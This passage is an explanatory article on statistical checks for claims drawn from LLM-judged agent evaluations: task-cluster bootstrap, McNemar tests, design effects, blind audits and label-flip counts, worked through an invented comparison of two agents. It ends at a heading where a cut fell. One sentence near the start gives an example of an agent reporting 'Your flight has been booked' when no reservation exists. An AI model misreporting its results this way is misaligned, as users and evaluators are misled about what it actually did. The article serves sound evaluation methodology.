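# Testing whether conclusions from LLM-judged agent evaluations hold up: label flips, blind audits, task-level resampling and leave-one-out checks

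## How a judged agent evaluation produces a claim, and where the claim can fail

An AI agent is a language model that works on a problem over many steps by calling tools, reading what they return and deciding what to do next. Developers compare agents by giving them the same problems and counting successes. For many problems, no program can decide whether the agent succeeded, so a second language model, the judge, reads the record of the agent's work and returns a verdict. Many claims that one agent, version or add-on beats another depend on these verdicts.

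Four checks test whether a claim of this kind holds up. An analyst can resample the tasks many times to see how much the result depends on which ones were included. The analyst can also count how many verdicts would have to be wrong before the conclusion failed, have other judges grade the same work without knowing which agent produced it, or recompute the result after removing one domain or one model. Blinding and counting how few changed outcomes would undo a finding come from clinical trials, while standard errors for clustered data come from survey statistics and econometrics. The names of these checks are not yet standard in agent evaluation, so the exact computation matters more than the name.

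### From a task to a claim

A task is one problem set to an agent, such as a bug to fix or a customer request to handle. An attempt is one run of an agent on a task, and its trajectory is the record of the agent's messages, its actions and their results. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a *trial* and a trajectory a *transcript*. It also distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. For example, an agent can end with the message "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation.

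The judge receives the instruction and the trajectory. A typical prompt, from *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests judges, asks the model to work out whether the trajectory completes the instruction, look for errors, explain its reasoning, and finish with a fixed marker for true or false. *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, instead gives each task 3 to 13 written criteria and runs the judge once per criterion, each time with the agent's complete action history and every screenshot.

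Researchers must choose a rule for converting a judge's verdict into a label, the success or failure that enters the analysis. *MyPCBench* reports both the weighted share of criteria that an agent meets and a stricter "perfect rate", which credits a task only if every criterion passes, so the same trajectories yield two quite different scores. Smaller choices also affect the labels. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a study of how judges grade successive versions of coding agents, Li (2026) asked the judge once more when its answer was unreadable, and recorded a failure if the second answer was unreadable too.

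An agent's success rate is the share of its attempts labeled as successes. The paired difference is the difference between two agents' success rates on the same tasks. A developer calculates an interval for that difference, finds that it excludes zero, and publishes the claim that the new agent is better. That claim is much broader than the result, which covers one set of tasks, one judge, and two particular combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

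### Why a language model does the grading

A program should check the result wherever it can, as Anthropic recommends. For example, a coding task can be checked by running the test suite, and a refund task by looking at the database. But *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent evaluations, points out that exact matching and state checks cannot assess the quality of an argument or a plan. Even where a state check is possible, it may take too much work to build. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, note that rule-based checkers for phone tasks need separate engineering for each task and scale poorly to new apps. Human experts could grade everything, but that would be too expensive for most evaluations.

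Evaluators therefore use the expensive methods only on a sample, to measure the judge. A reference label comes from a more trusted source than the judge, such as executed tests, a database state or expert review. Two rates describe how the judge's labels compare with the reference labels. The true-positive rate is the share of successful attempts that the judge passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it passes. Suppose a judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and an agent succeeds on half its tasks. The judge correctly passes 45% of all attempts and wrongly passes another 10%, so the agent's reported success rate is 55%.

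Both rates are needed, because a judge that passes everything has a perfect true-positive rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash was not far from this in Li's main experiment, where judges saw a software issue and an agent's proposed patch, and the reference was whether the repository's tests passed. For the median agent, Gemini accepted about 90% of the patches that passed and about 66% of those that failed.

Reference labels can be wrong as well. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. According to Anthropic, the benchmark's grader had marked down the answer "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After the company fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Experts can also disagree about the right label. Two experts who labelled the same 84 web-agent trajectories agreed 89.3% of the time. Li therefore treats test results and database states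 as reference standards rather than ground truth, which seems right.

### The comparison of agents A and B

In the invented example used from here on, agents A and B each attempt the same 200 tasks once, 50 in each of four domains, and one judge labels all 400 attempts.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| **A fails** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **Total** | 118 | 82 | 200 |

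A succeeds on 50% of the tasks and B on 59%, a difference of 9 percentage points.

How much of that could be luck in the choice of tasks? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes to treat the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody observes; the quantity of interest is then the difference over the whole pool. Because both agents faced the same tasks, the analyst can compare them task by task. Each task contributes +1 if only B passes, −1 if only A passes, and 0 otherwise. Writing $d_i$ for these values and $n$ for the number of tasks, the standard error of the average difference is

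$$SE = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(d_i)/n} \approx 3.2 \text{ points.}$$

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 2.8 to 15.2 points.

Pairing the results by task reduces the standard error. Tasks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and subtracting within each task removes that shared difficulty from the noise. An analyst who treated the two success rates as coming from unrelated sets of tasks would get a standard error of about 5 points and an interval from −0.7 to 18.7, which includes zero.

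The 95% means that if analysts repeatedly computed such intervals in settings where the assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This does not imply that the true difference has a 95% chance of lying in this particular interval, between 2.8 and 15.2.

The McNemar test approaches the same data from another side. It ignores the 88 tasks that both agents passed and the 70 that both failed, since neither group favours one agent over the other. That leaves 42 tasks on which the agents differ, and B won 30 of them. If the agents were equally good, each of the 42 would be as likely to go to A as to B, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test adds up the chances of every split at least as lopsided as 30 to 12, in either direction:

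$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{42}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{42} \approx 0.008.$$

The exact version is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, computed its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference and found an average of 2%, against a nominal limit of 5%. They prefer a "mid-p" variant that counts the observed split at half weight. It gives a p-value of about 0.005 here, so the choice between the two doesn't affect the conclusion. The choice does matter in one of their own examples, with 161 cancer patients, where the exact test gives 0.053 and the mid-p variant 0.035, on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 threshold.

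The 0.008 is a p-value, not the probability that A and B are equally good. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misunderstandings of p-values in every group. One common mistake was reading the p-value as the probability of a hypothesis.

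Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define a p-value more carefully as the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were true. The calculation for A and B assumes that the two agents are equally good, that the 200 tasks are independent, and that the labels are right, or at least not wrong in a way that favours B. A p-value of 0.008 is a reason to doubt these assumptions taken together, but it doesn't show which of them are wrong.

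### Four ways "B is better" can fail

**Too few independent tasks.** Suppose the 200 tasks are really 100 problems, each entered twice with slightly different wording, and both copies always get the same result. The evidence is then 15 problems for B against 6 for A, and the exact p-value rises from 0.008 to 0.078 even though neither agent's success rate has changed. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem, because five runs per task would give each agent 1,000 attempts but still only 200 tasks. The testing environment can also make attempts dependent, and Anthropic warns that this happens when several fail because of the same memory limit. The task-cluster bootstrap accounts for repeated attempts by resampling whole tasks many times, each with all its attempts and labels, and recomputing the difference between the agents each time. Near-copies of a problem have to be resampled together,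 or the confidence interval will be too narrow.

**Wrong labels.** B's lead of 18 tasks rests on 400 labels. The best judge that Wang and colleagues tested on phone agents matched human labels on 90.9% of trajectories. At that rate, about 36 of the 400 labels would be wrong, twice the lead. Errors that fell evenly on both agents would partly cancel, so 36 errors would not necessarily overturn the conclusion, but a smaller number could if most of them favored B. An analyst can compute the flip count, which is the smallest number of labels that must change for the stated conclusion to fail, and compare it with the rate at which labels change when someone judges the same items again.

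**The judge may treat A and B differently.** For example, B may write confident closing summaries that the judge credits too much, so that more of B's failures pass. Adding tasks only narrows the interval around the wrong value. In Li's study, one judge confidently reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents. A blind audit addresses part of the problem. Other judges regrade the attempts without seeing which agent produced them, what the original label was or what the evaluator hoped to find. Hiding the agent's name removes any favour that depends on it, but the judges still see the summaries. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that a judge's errors can vary with the length of a trajectory or the kind of failure even when the judge doesn't know which agent it is grading. To catch these errors, the evaluator also needs reference labels for attempts by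 both agents.

**A result that comes from one domain or model.** B's 18-task lead may be spread over all four domains or come from just one. In the extreme case, B leads by 36 points on the 50 tasks in one domain and the two agents are level on the other 150. The average lead is still 9 points and the McNemar test still gives 0.008, but "B is better" describes the result poorly. The same problem arises when a developer tests an add-on with several language models and one of them accounts for the whole average gain. Leave-one-out analysis checks for this by recomputing the result with each domain, model, benchmark or judge removed in turn.

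Passing one of these checks is no evidence of passing another, because each depends on an assumption that the others test. The bootstrap redraws tasks with their labels attached, so a judge's bias toward B carries over into every redraw. A high flip count means that many labels would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, but it doesn't show whether the tasks are near-copies of each other. Blind judges might confirm all 400 labels even when the entire lead comes from a single domain. A lead that remains after removing any one domain can still come from a judge with the same bias in all four.

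## The task-cluster bootstrap and the case for counting tasks, not attempts

Agents often pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators run each task several times. If an analyst then calculates the standard error using the number of attempts instead of the number of tasks, the confidence interval is usually too narrow. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so five attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of five tasks.

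There is a good case for correcting this mistake first, because it can occur in any evaluation that repeats attempts, and correcting it takes no new runs or labels, only a table that records which task each attempt belongs to. The mistake also gets worse as the number of attempts per task grows. Each doubling makes the miscalculated interval about 30% narrower, while the real uncertainty about how the agents would do on other tasks soon stops falling.

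In language-model evaluation, the argument goes back to Miller, who applied clustered standard errors to sets of questions. DROP, a reading test, has about 16 questions per passage, and clustering by passage made its standard error 3.05 times as large as treating every question as independent. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has each of its maths questions in ten languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage. Miller concluded that the intervals in Meta's technical report on Llama 3 were probably too narrow on reading tests. Because clustering can triple a standard error or barely change it, the analyst has to measure its effect in each evaluation.

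### How much information repeated attempts add

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the attempts at one task are. Suppose an agent has probability $x_i$ of success on task $i$. Its results vary partly because some tasks are harder than others, and partly because the agent is erratic on each one. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks:

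$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \mathrm{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}.$$

It is 0 if every task is equally hard for the agent, and 1 if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest.

With $m$ attempts at every task, the variance of the agent's success rate is larger than it would be for the same number of independent attempts by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

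The formula follows from counting pairs of attempts on the same task. Each attempt is paired with $m-1$ others, and each pairing adds a covariance of $\rho$ times the variance of a single label. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office work in simulated email, calendar, document and chat services, provides a realistic value of $\rho$. In a pilot, one agent ran 30 times on each of 40 tasks, and the intraclass correlation was 0.48. At that correlation, an evaluation with five attempts on each of 40 tasks has a design effect of $1 + 4 \times 0.48 = 2.92$, so its 200 attempts provide about as much information as 68 independent ones. If the agent succeeds half the time, the standard error of its success rate is 6.0 percentage points, compared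 with 3.5 from the usual formula for 200 independent attempts.

More attempts at the same 40 tasks would hardly help. Thirty attempts per task, 1,200 in all, give about as much information as 80 independent attempts, and the limit for any number of attempts is $40/0.48$, or about 83. The same 200 attempts spread over 200 different tasks would give as much information as 200 independent attempts.

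The figure of 0.48 comes from one agent on one set of tasks. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation in seven collections of trajectories, where the attempts at a task could come from different agents. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.81 in six collections and zero in the seventh, which had only 21 trajectories. The largest design effect was 17.6, for 520 terminal sessions on 13 tasks, so those sessions gave about as much information as 30 independent ones.

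Repeated attempts still have some value. In Miller's example, where the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second attempt at every task cuts the variance by a third and six attempts cut it by five-ninths, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repeats also show how reliably an agent handles a single task, which a developer may want to know, though a few runs give little information about this. According to the documentation of the *evalpower* software library, 16 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 17%.

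### The algorithm, step by step

The task-cluster bootstrap simulates rerunning the evaluation with different tasks by drawing from the existing ones. For agents A and B with several attempts at each task, the procedure is as follows.

1. For each task, average the labels of A's attempts and, separately, the labels of B's.
2. Subtract A's average from B's. This gives one paired difference per task, and the mean of these differences is the reported result.
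3. Draw tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original list. Some tasks come up twice or more, and over a third of the list does not come up at all. Each task brings all its attempts with it, by both agents, with every judge's label attached.
4. Compute the mean difference for the redrawn list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, typically 10,000, and sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

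Four tasks are enough to show the mechanics.

| Task | A passes | B passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +0.2 |

The mean difference is 0.15 in B's favour. One redraw might pick tasks 1, 1, 3 and 4, with a mean of 0.30. Another might pick 2, 3, 3 and 4, with a mean of −0.05. The mean varies this much between redraws because it depends heavily on task 1. Running more attempts at task 1, even dozens, would not reduce that variation much.

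Averaging within each task before averaging across tasks matters when the number of attempts varies. Li and colleagues lost 36 of their planned 7,260 attempts to infrastructure failures. If an analyst pools all the labels instead, a task with five surviving attempts gets more weight than a task with three, for reasons unrelated to the agents.

For the original comparison of A and B, with 200 tasks and one attempt each, the bootstrap gives an interval of about 3 to 15 points, close to the formula's 2.8 to 15.2. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the quantity being estimated is complicated, which seems right for a plain difference in success rates. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as a model's rank on a leaderboard.

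Both versions have since come into use. Li and colleagues bootstrap whole tasks for every interval they report, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes a function that redraws whole clusters.

### What goes wrong when attempts or judge calls are redrawn

Suppose the agents still differed on 42 of the 200 tasks, but B won 24 of them and A won 18, which reduces B's lead to 3 points. The interval would then run from −3.3 to 9.3. Because it includes zero, a careful developer would not claim that B is better.

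Now the developer runs both agents four more times on every task, and every attempt turns out like the first. The developer has learned that the agents are consistent, but nothing about how they would do on other tasks. Redrawing the 1,000 pairs of attempts individually nevertheless gives an interval from 0.2 to 5.8, which excludes zero. If three judges then label every attempt and always agree, redrawing individual verdicts narrows the interval further, to between 1.4 and 4.6. Redrawing tasks gives −3.3 to 9.3 whether each agent has one attempt per task, five attempts, or five attempts labeled by three judges.

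Real attempts and real judges are less uniform than this, but the choice between counting tasks and counting attempts can still decide a published comparison. On 20 of the tasks in ClawsBench, with five attempts each, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 63% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 39%. Li and colleagues compared the two task by task and obtained a p-value of 0.006. Because they were making 45 comparisons, their correction required the smallest p-value to fall below about 0.001, so they did not treat the gap as established. An analyst who treated the 100 attempts per model as independent would have obtained a p-value of about 0.0005 and called the gap significant. The bootstrap over tasks puts Opus's success rate between 42% and 82%, while counting attempts would narrow that range to between about 54% and 72%.

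Some analysts overcorrect by redrawing tasks and then redrawing the attempts within each task. This makes the interval too wide because it counts the agents' run-to-run noise twice. Each task average comes from a handful of runs, so the variation between averages already includes that noise. Step 3 therefore keeps every attempt.

### Why a difference needs its own correlation

The design effect of 2.92 applies to one agent's success rate and should not be applied to the difference between two agents. Subtracting one agent's success rate from the other's within each task removes the difficulty they share, leaving the variation in B's advantage over A from task to task.

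Write $x_{A,i}$ and $x_{B,i}$ for the two agents' probabilities of success on task $i$, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ for their average run-to-run variances. With $m$ attempts each, the paired difference $d_i$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(d_i) = \mathrm{Var}(x_{B,i} - x_{A,i}) + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{m}.$$

More attempts per task shrink only the second term. The intraclass correlation of the difference is the first term's share of the total when $m = 1$.

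Suppose both agents succeed about half the time, each has an intraclass correlation of 0.48, and each attempts 40 tasks five times. The result then depends on how closely their success probabilities move together across tasks:

| Correlation between A's and B's success probabilities | Intraclass correlation of the difference | Design effect | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 2.92 | 8.5 points |
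| 0.5 | 0.32 | 2.26 | 6.6 points |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.62 | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.6 points |

The single-agent figure applies only when entirely different tasks are hard for each agent. Two versions of the same agent are probably nearer the bottom of the table.

Counting attempts instead of tasks can also make a comparison look less certain than it is. If an analyst ignores both the clustering and the pairing, and treats all 400 attempts as independent, the standard error is 5.0 points. That is exactly right when the correlation between the agents is 0.8, because the two mistakes cancel, but too large when the agents are more similar. In either case, the analyst can calculate the standard error from the spread of the per-task differences, which already reflects all these correlations, without estimating them separately.

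### How many tasks are enough

Many agent evaluations are small when measured by the number of tasks rather than attempts. The top five models in ClawsBench are within 10 points of one another, and the benchmark cannot rank them.

In *CATCHBENCH*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how much larger a dataset would have to be to settle whether two failure detectors met a performance bar. Detectors are programs that read the record of an agent's run and score how likely the run is to have failed. The bar was a 0.70 probability of scoring a failed run higher than a successful one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. No detector reached it on 660 runs from tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, but the intervals for two detectors that read the complete record were too wide to rule out that they meet it. If the observed effects held, settling the question would take about 410 clusters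 for one detector and 434 for the other. Tau-bench has 165 tasks, so if the clusters are tasks, the dataset would need to be about two and a half times as large.

Those numbers are for comparing each detector with a fixed threshold. Comparing the detectors with each other requires a different calculation, because pairing removes some noise but the gap between them may be much smaller. Zhao and colleagues had that problem in another part of the same benchmark, where language models had to find the step at which a run went wrong. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 45% correct, but 126 runs were too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the next three models.

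### When there are only a few tasks

With few tasks, the percentile interval becomes unreliable. The bootstrap treats the observed spread between tasks as the true spread, which 12 or 20 tasks can only roughly estimate. For roughly bell-shaped data, the percentile interval is about 15% narrower than the standard small-sample interval with 12 tasks, about 9% narrower with 20, and less than 1% narrower with 200. The interval is even less reliable when the data are skewed, for example when B's whole lead comes from two tasks that happen to be on the list.

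The simplest fix is to compute the standard error from the per-task differences and replace 1.96 with the value from Student's t distribution, which is 2.09 for 20 tasks and 2.20 for 12. This corrects the width of the interval but does not account for skew.

Econometricians often use the wild-cluster bootstrap instead. It keeps every cluster in every redraw and randomly flips the signs of the clusters' deviations, usually assuming no true difference. The analyst then checks how often the flipped data produce a result as extreme as the real one. With one difference per task, this is close to the sign-flip test in Chandrahas's library, which tries every combination of signs for 12 or fewer items. Having few tasks limits how small the p-value can be. Five tasks allow only 32 combinations of signs, so even if B wins all five by the same margin, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

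Hierarchical models go further and describe how the tasks vary. A simple one for A and B is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{success}) = \mu + u_i + (\beta + v_i)\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 for agent B and 0 for A, $u_i$ is the easiness of task $i$, $\beta$ is B's average advantage, and $v_i$ is the extra advantage that B has on that task. The model assumes that the values of $u_i$ and $v_i$ come from bell-shaped distributions and estimates how wide those are. It can therefore treat a task with five failures out of five as very hard without concluding that success there is impossible.

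*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a study at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compares the cluster bootstrap with naive intervals, a bootstrap over individual items and Bayesian hierarchical models. It uses question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark, and repeats the agent comparison with less data. The naive intervals and the item bootstrap, which don't account for the grouping, gave biased estimates that could make models look significantly different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the grouping, but its estimates changed considerably with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

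That counts against the bootstrap when tasks are scarce. But a hierarchical model can be stable without being accurate, because its stability comes partly from assumptions that fill in for missing data, and 12 tasks are too few to check whether the assumed distributions are right. An analyst with few tasks would do well to report both the model's interval and the one based on Student's t, and to be wary of a conclusion that only one of them supports.

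Gan and colleagues offer evidence that redrawing tasks can work with as few as 20. They wanted a judge to decide some trajectories alone and a person to decide the rest, with a certificate that the judge's error rate on its share would stay below a limit. Their procedure tries 40 cut-offs for the judge's score. For each one, it redraws the tasks many times, recomputes the error rate, and accepts the cut-off only if the 99.875th percentile of those rates is below the limit. They simulated data with 20, 50, 100 and 500 tasks and with correlations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, ran 300 trials of each combination, and checked the chosen cut-off against 150,000 fresh trajectories. In every combination, the true error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials, compared with the 5% allowed by the certificate.

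But the 99.875th percentile is a much stricter requirement than the 97.5th percentile of an ordinary interval. The simulation supports using this cautious procedure with 20 tasks, but it does not show that an ordinary 95% interval for the difference between two agents would contain the true difference 95% of the time.

The same study has mixed evidence on how much harm counting trajectories does. On one collection of web tasks, with 32 tasks and a correlation of 0.80, the judge could decide 98% of trajectories under the usual certificate, with an error limit of 20%. When Gan and colleagues redrew the tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of redraws, rather than the promised 5%. But the usual certificate held in all three simulations they built specifically to make it fail. Methods with exact guarantees were not a workable alternative. For instance, using only one trajectory per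 task left too little data to certify anything in any of the seven collections.

### Tasks that share a template or a repository

Redrawing tasks assumes that the tasks are independent, but many are not. In their survey of other benchmarks, Li and colleagues report that WorkBench has 690 tasks built from 69 templates. CRMArena, which tests agents on customer-management software, has 1,170 tasks built from only 9 templates. An agent that misunderstands one CRMArena template may fail more than a hundred tasks for the same reason.

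As with near-copies of a problem, all the tasks from a template have to enter or leave the redraw together. Miller's formula for clustered paired differences does the same without resampling:

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where $c$ runs over the clusters and $n$ is the number of tasks. The inner sum adds up the deviations within a cluster before squaring. If they all point the same way, they reinforce one another and the standard error grows. If they point in different directions, they cancel.

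Suppose again that A and B's 200 tasks are 100 problems entered twice. The standard error rises from 3.2 to 4.5 points, and the interval now runs from 0.2 to 17.8 points, barely excluding zero. But the exact McNemar test on the 100 problems gave a p-value of 0.078. When two reasonable methods disagree about a result, it is too weak to support a firm claim.

Software benchmarks have a similar structure, because many of their tasks come from the same repository. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied this on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 repositories. They mainly study the winner's curse, in which the top entry on a leaderboard tends to be there partly through luck, so its score overstates its ability. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks and re-ranked all 173 entries each time. They drew fewer than 500 because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for ranks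 when entries are nearly tied.

The two leaders shared a score of 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate to be 0.9 points too high. Each came first in about 30% of redraws, and the third entry came first in 26%. Thirteen entries formed a leading group that could not be ranked from the results on the 500 tasks. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

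Using the 12 repositories as the clusters hardly changes the estimated overstatement. In this comparison, redrawing tasks from the whole pool gave 1.12 points, resampling tasks from the same repository together gave 1.16, and keeping the mix of repositories roughly fixed gave 1.20. A likely explanation, as with paired differences, is that a repository that is hard for one leading entry is hard for the others too, so shared difficulty has little effect on which entry comes first.

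This is reassuring about the size of the correction to the winning score. It does not show that the order of the entries, or the leading group of 13, would stay the same with repositories as clusters. With only 12 clusters, all the small-sample problems apply. The result also does not carry over to other benchmarks. Xu and colleagues warn that the telecom tasks in Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, could be more sensitive to the choice of unit.

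A sensible rule is to redraw the largest unit whose members might give the same agent an advantage for the same reason, as long as there are enough of those units. A and B's tasks fall into four domains, and redrawing four domains gives only 35 different combinations, far too few for a useful interval. With so few domains, it makes more sense to remove one at a time and see what changes.

### Whether a fixed list of tasks is a sample of anything

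Miller treats the tasks as a random draw from a larger pool, but hardly anyone builds a benchmark that way. Developers write tasks that interest them, discard the broken ones and keep those that are difficult for current models. A critic can fairly object that 200 hand-picked tasks are not a sample from any real pool, so a standard error computed as if they were is meaningless.

The strength of this argument depends on the claim. "B does better than A on these 200 tasks" concerns only those tasks, so the remaining uncertainty comes from how much the agents' results vary between attempts. An analyst can estimate it by keeping every task and resampling the attempts within each one. In the earlier example with 40 tasks and a correlation of 0.8 between the agents, the standard error falls from 5.0 to 3.6 points. A company that will run an agent on exactly the same jobs every night needs this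 smaller figure. It cannot be computed from the original comparison of A and B, because that requires repeated attempts at each task and the comparison had only one.

Most claims go beyond the tasks on the list. A developer who says that B is better at handling customer requests is including requests that nobody has written yet. The choice of tasks then adds uncertainty, even if the pool they come from is hard to define. The bootstrap estimates how much the difference would vary if new tasks differed from these about as much as these differ from one another. It cannot correct for a list that leaves out long requests or happens to suit B, so for these broader claims the interval is best read as the minimum uncertainty.

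The calculation does rest on an assumption about the pool, as the critic says, but the number of attempts is still not the better count. Even for the narrow claim about the list, the analyst has to keep track of which attempts belong to which task.

### Judge bias survives every redraw

The bootstrap accounts for some judge error. A judge's occasional random mistakes increase the spread of the per-task differences, which widens the interval. An error that consistently favours one agent does not widen it, because every redraw repeats the error.

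Suppose B's true lead is 4 points and the judge adds 5 more by passing too many of B's failures. The measured lead is then 9 points. With 200 tasks, the interval runs from 2.8 to 15.2, which still includes the true lead. With 2,000 tasks, it narrows to between 7.0 and 11.0 and no longer includes the true lead.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by taking their labels from the state of a database instead of a judge. Gan and colleagues need labels from experts or another trusted source before they can certify anything. Xu and colleagues take the published labels as given and say that the effect of rerunning the judges needs separate assessment. A and B have only a judge's labels. Until a paired audit compares these labels with reference labels, the interval describes only how the judge's verdicts would vary with the choice of tasks.

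## Label-flip analysis and the number of wrong labels that would overturn a result

Resampling the tasks leaves all 400 of the judge's labels unchanged. An analyst who distrusts the judge can instead count how many labels would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion that B is better.

The count needs no new runs, no second judge and no theory of how the judge makes mistakes. A large count can also support a result. If B had led by 60 of the 200 tasks, wiping out the lead would take at least 60 wrong labels, 15% of the total, all in B's favor. A reader could then accept that B was ahead without trusting the judge very much. B's actual lead of 18 tasks is too small for that, since even the best judge in Wang and colleagues' study would make about twice that many mistakes. An auditor can also use the count to decide how much error to look for, and on which tasks.

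Researchers use "label flipping" for three different procedures. The flip count is the smallest number of label changes that would overturn a conclusion. In a random-flip test, the analyst repeatedly changes a fixed share of labels at random and measures how the result changes. The re-judging change rate is the share of labels that change when the same items are judged again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found a rate of about 5% for one judge on two chat benchmarks, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an average of 13.6% with the judges set to vary their output. Blind audits provide this kind of rate for agents.

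### From clinical trials to paired agents

*Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) traces the flip count to Feinstein's 1990 "unit fragility index". Feinstein changed two outcomes, keeping the row and column totals fixed, and measured how much the estimate moved. Suppose 40 of 50 treated patients and 26 of 50 controls recover. Moving one recovery from the treated group to the controls cuts the difference from 28 percentage points to 24.

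In 2014, Walsh and colleagues turned this into a count of patients, called the fragility index. Starting with a statistically significant trial, the analyst changes one patient in the group with fewer events from a non-event to an event, then recalculates the p-value with Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate groups. The analyst repeats this until the p-value reaches 0.05, and the index is the number of patients changed. For the trial with 40 and 26 recoveries, the index is 4.

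The rule about which group to change can fail when the groups differ in size. In a long-running American health study that Alexander and colleagues reanalyze, 102 of 428 people who quit smoking later died, compared with 216 of 1,201 who continued. The quitters had fewer deaths but a higher death rate, so adding deaths among them would widen the gap. Alexander and colleagues therefore allow changes in either group and either direction. Changing six quitters from dead to alive is enough to lose significance. (The association says little about quitting itself. It is no longer significant after an adjustment for years of smoking.)

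The same idea works for two agents on the same tasks, with the McNemar test in place of Fisher's:

1. Write down the conclusion and what would count as its failure, such as an exact p-value of 0.05 or more.
2. List the label changes that hurt B. These are B's passes becoming failures and A's failures becoming passes.
3. Try each kind of change on one label, recalculate, and keep the one that brings the conclusion closest to failing.
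4. Repeat until the conclusion fails, and count the changes.

With one attempt per task, the data fit in a two-by-two table, and a program can check every combination of label changes to confirm that no smaller number would overturn the result.

### The flip count for A and B

B alone passed 30 tasks and A alone passed 12. Four kinds of label change work against B:

| Label changed | Tasks available | Effect on the disagreements | Changes needed to reach p = 0.05 |
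|---|---|---|---|
| B's pass becomes a failure where A also passed | 88 | A wins one more | 4 |
| A's failure becomes a pass where B also failed | 70 | A wins one more | 4 |
| B's pass becomes a failure where A failed | 30 | B wins one fewer | 6 |
| A's failure becomes a pass where B passed | 30 | B wins one fewer | 6 |

With changes of the first kind, the exact p-value rises from 0.008 to 0.014, 0.023, 0.036 and then 0.054. The flip count for statistical significance is therefore 4, or 1% of the labels.

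Every change in the table cuts B's lead by one task, but some kinds of change overturn the result with fewer wrong labels than others. After four changes of any kind, B leads by 14 tasks. The split is 30 to 16 if the changes gave A new wins (p = 0.054) and 26 to 12 if they took wins away from B (p = 0.034). The second p-value is lower because the split is more lopsided. The result therefore takes the fewest wrong labels to overturn when they are on tasks where the agents appeared to do equally well.

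The number of label changes needed to overturn a result depends on the conclusion and the test, so a flip count is hard to interpret if either is left out. For the conclusion that B scored higher on these 200 tasks, 18 changes produce a tie and 19 put A ahead, which is a little under 5% of the labels. If a developer needs an improvement of at least 5 points to justify B's higher price, 9 changes are enough to overturn that conclusion. With the mid-p version of the McNemar test, or the ordinary interval for the difference, it takes 5 changes instead of 4 to lose significance.

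### When attempts repeat

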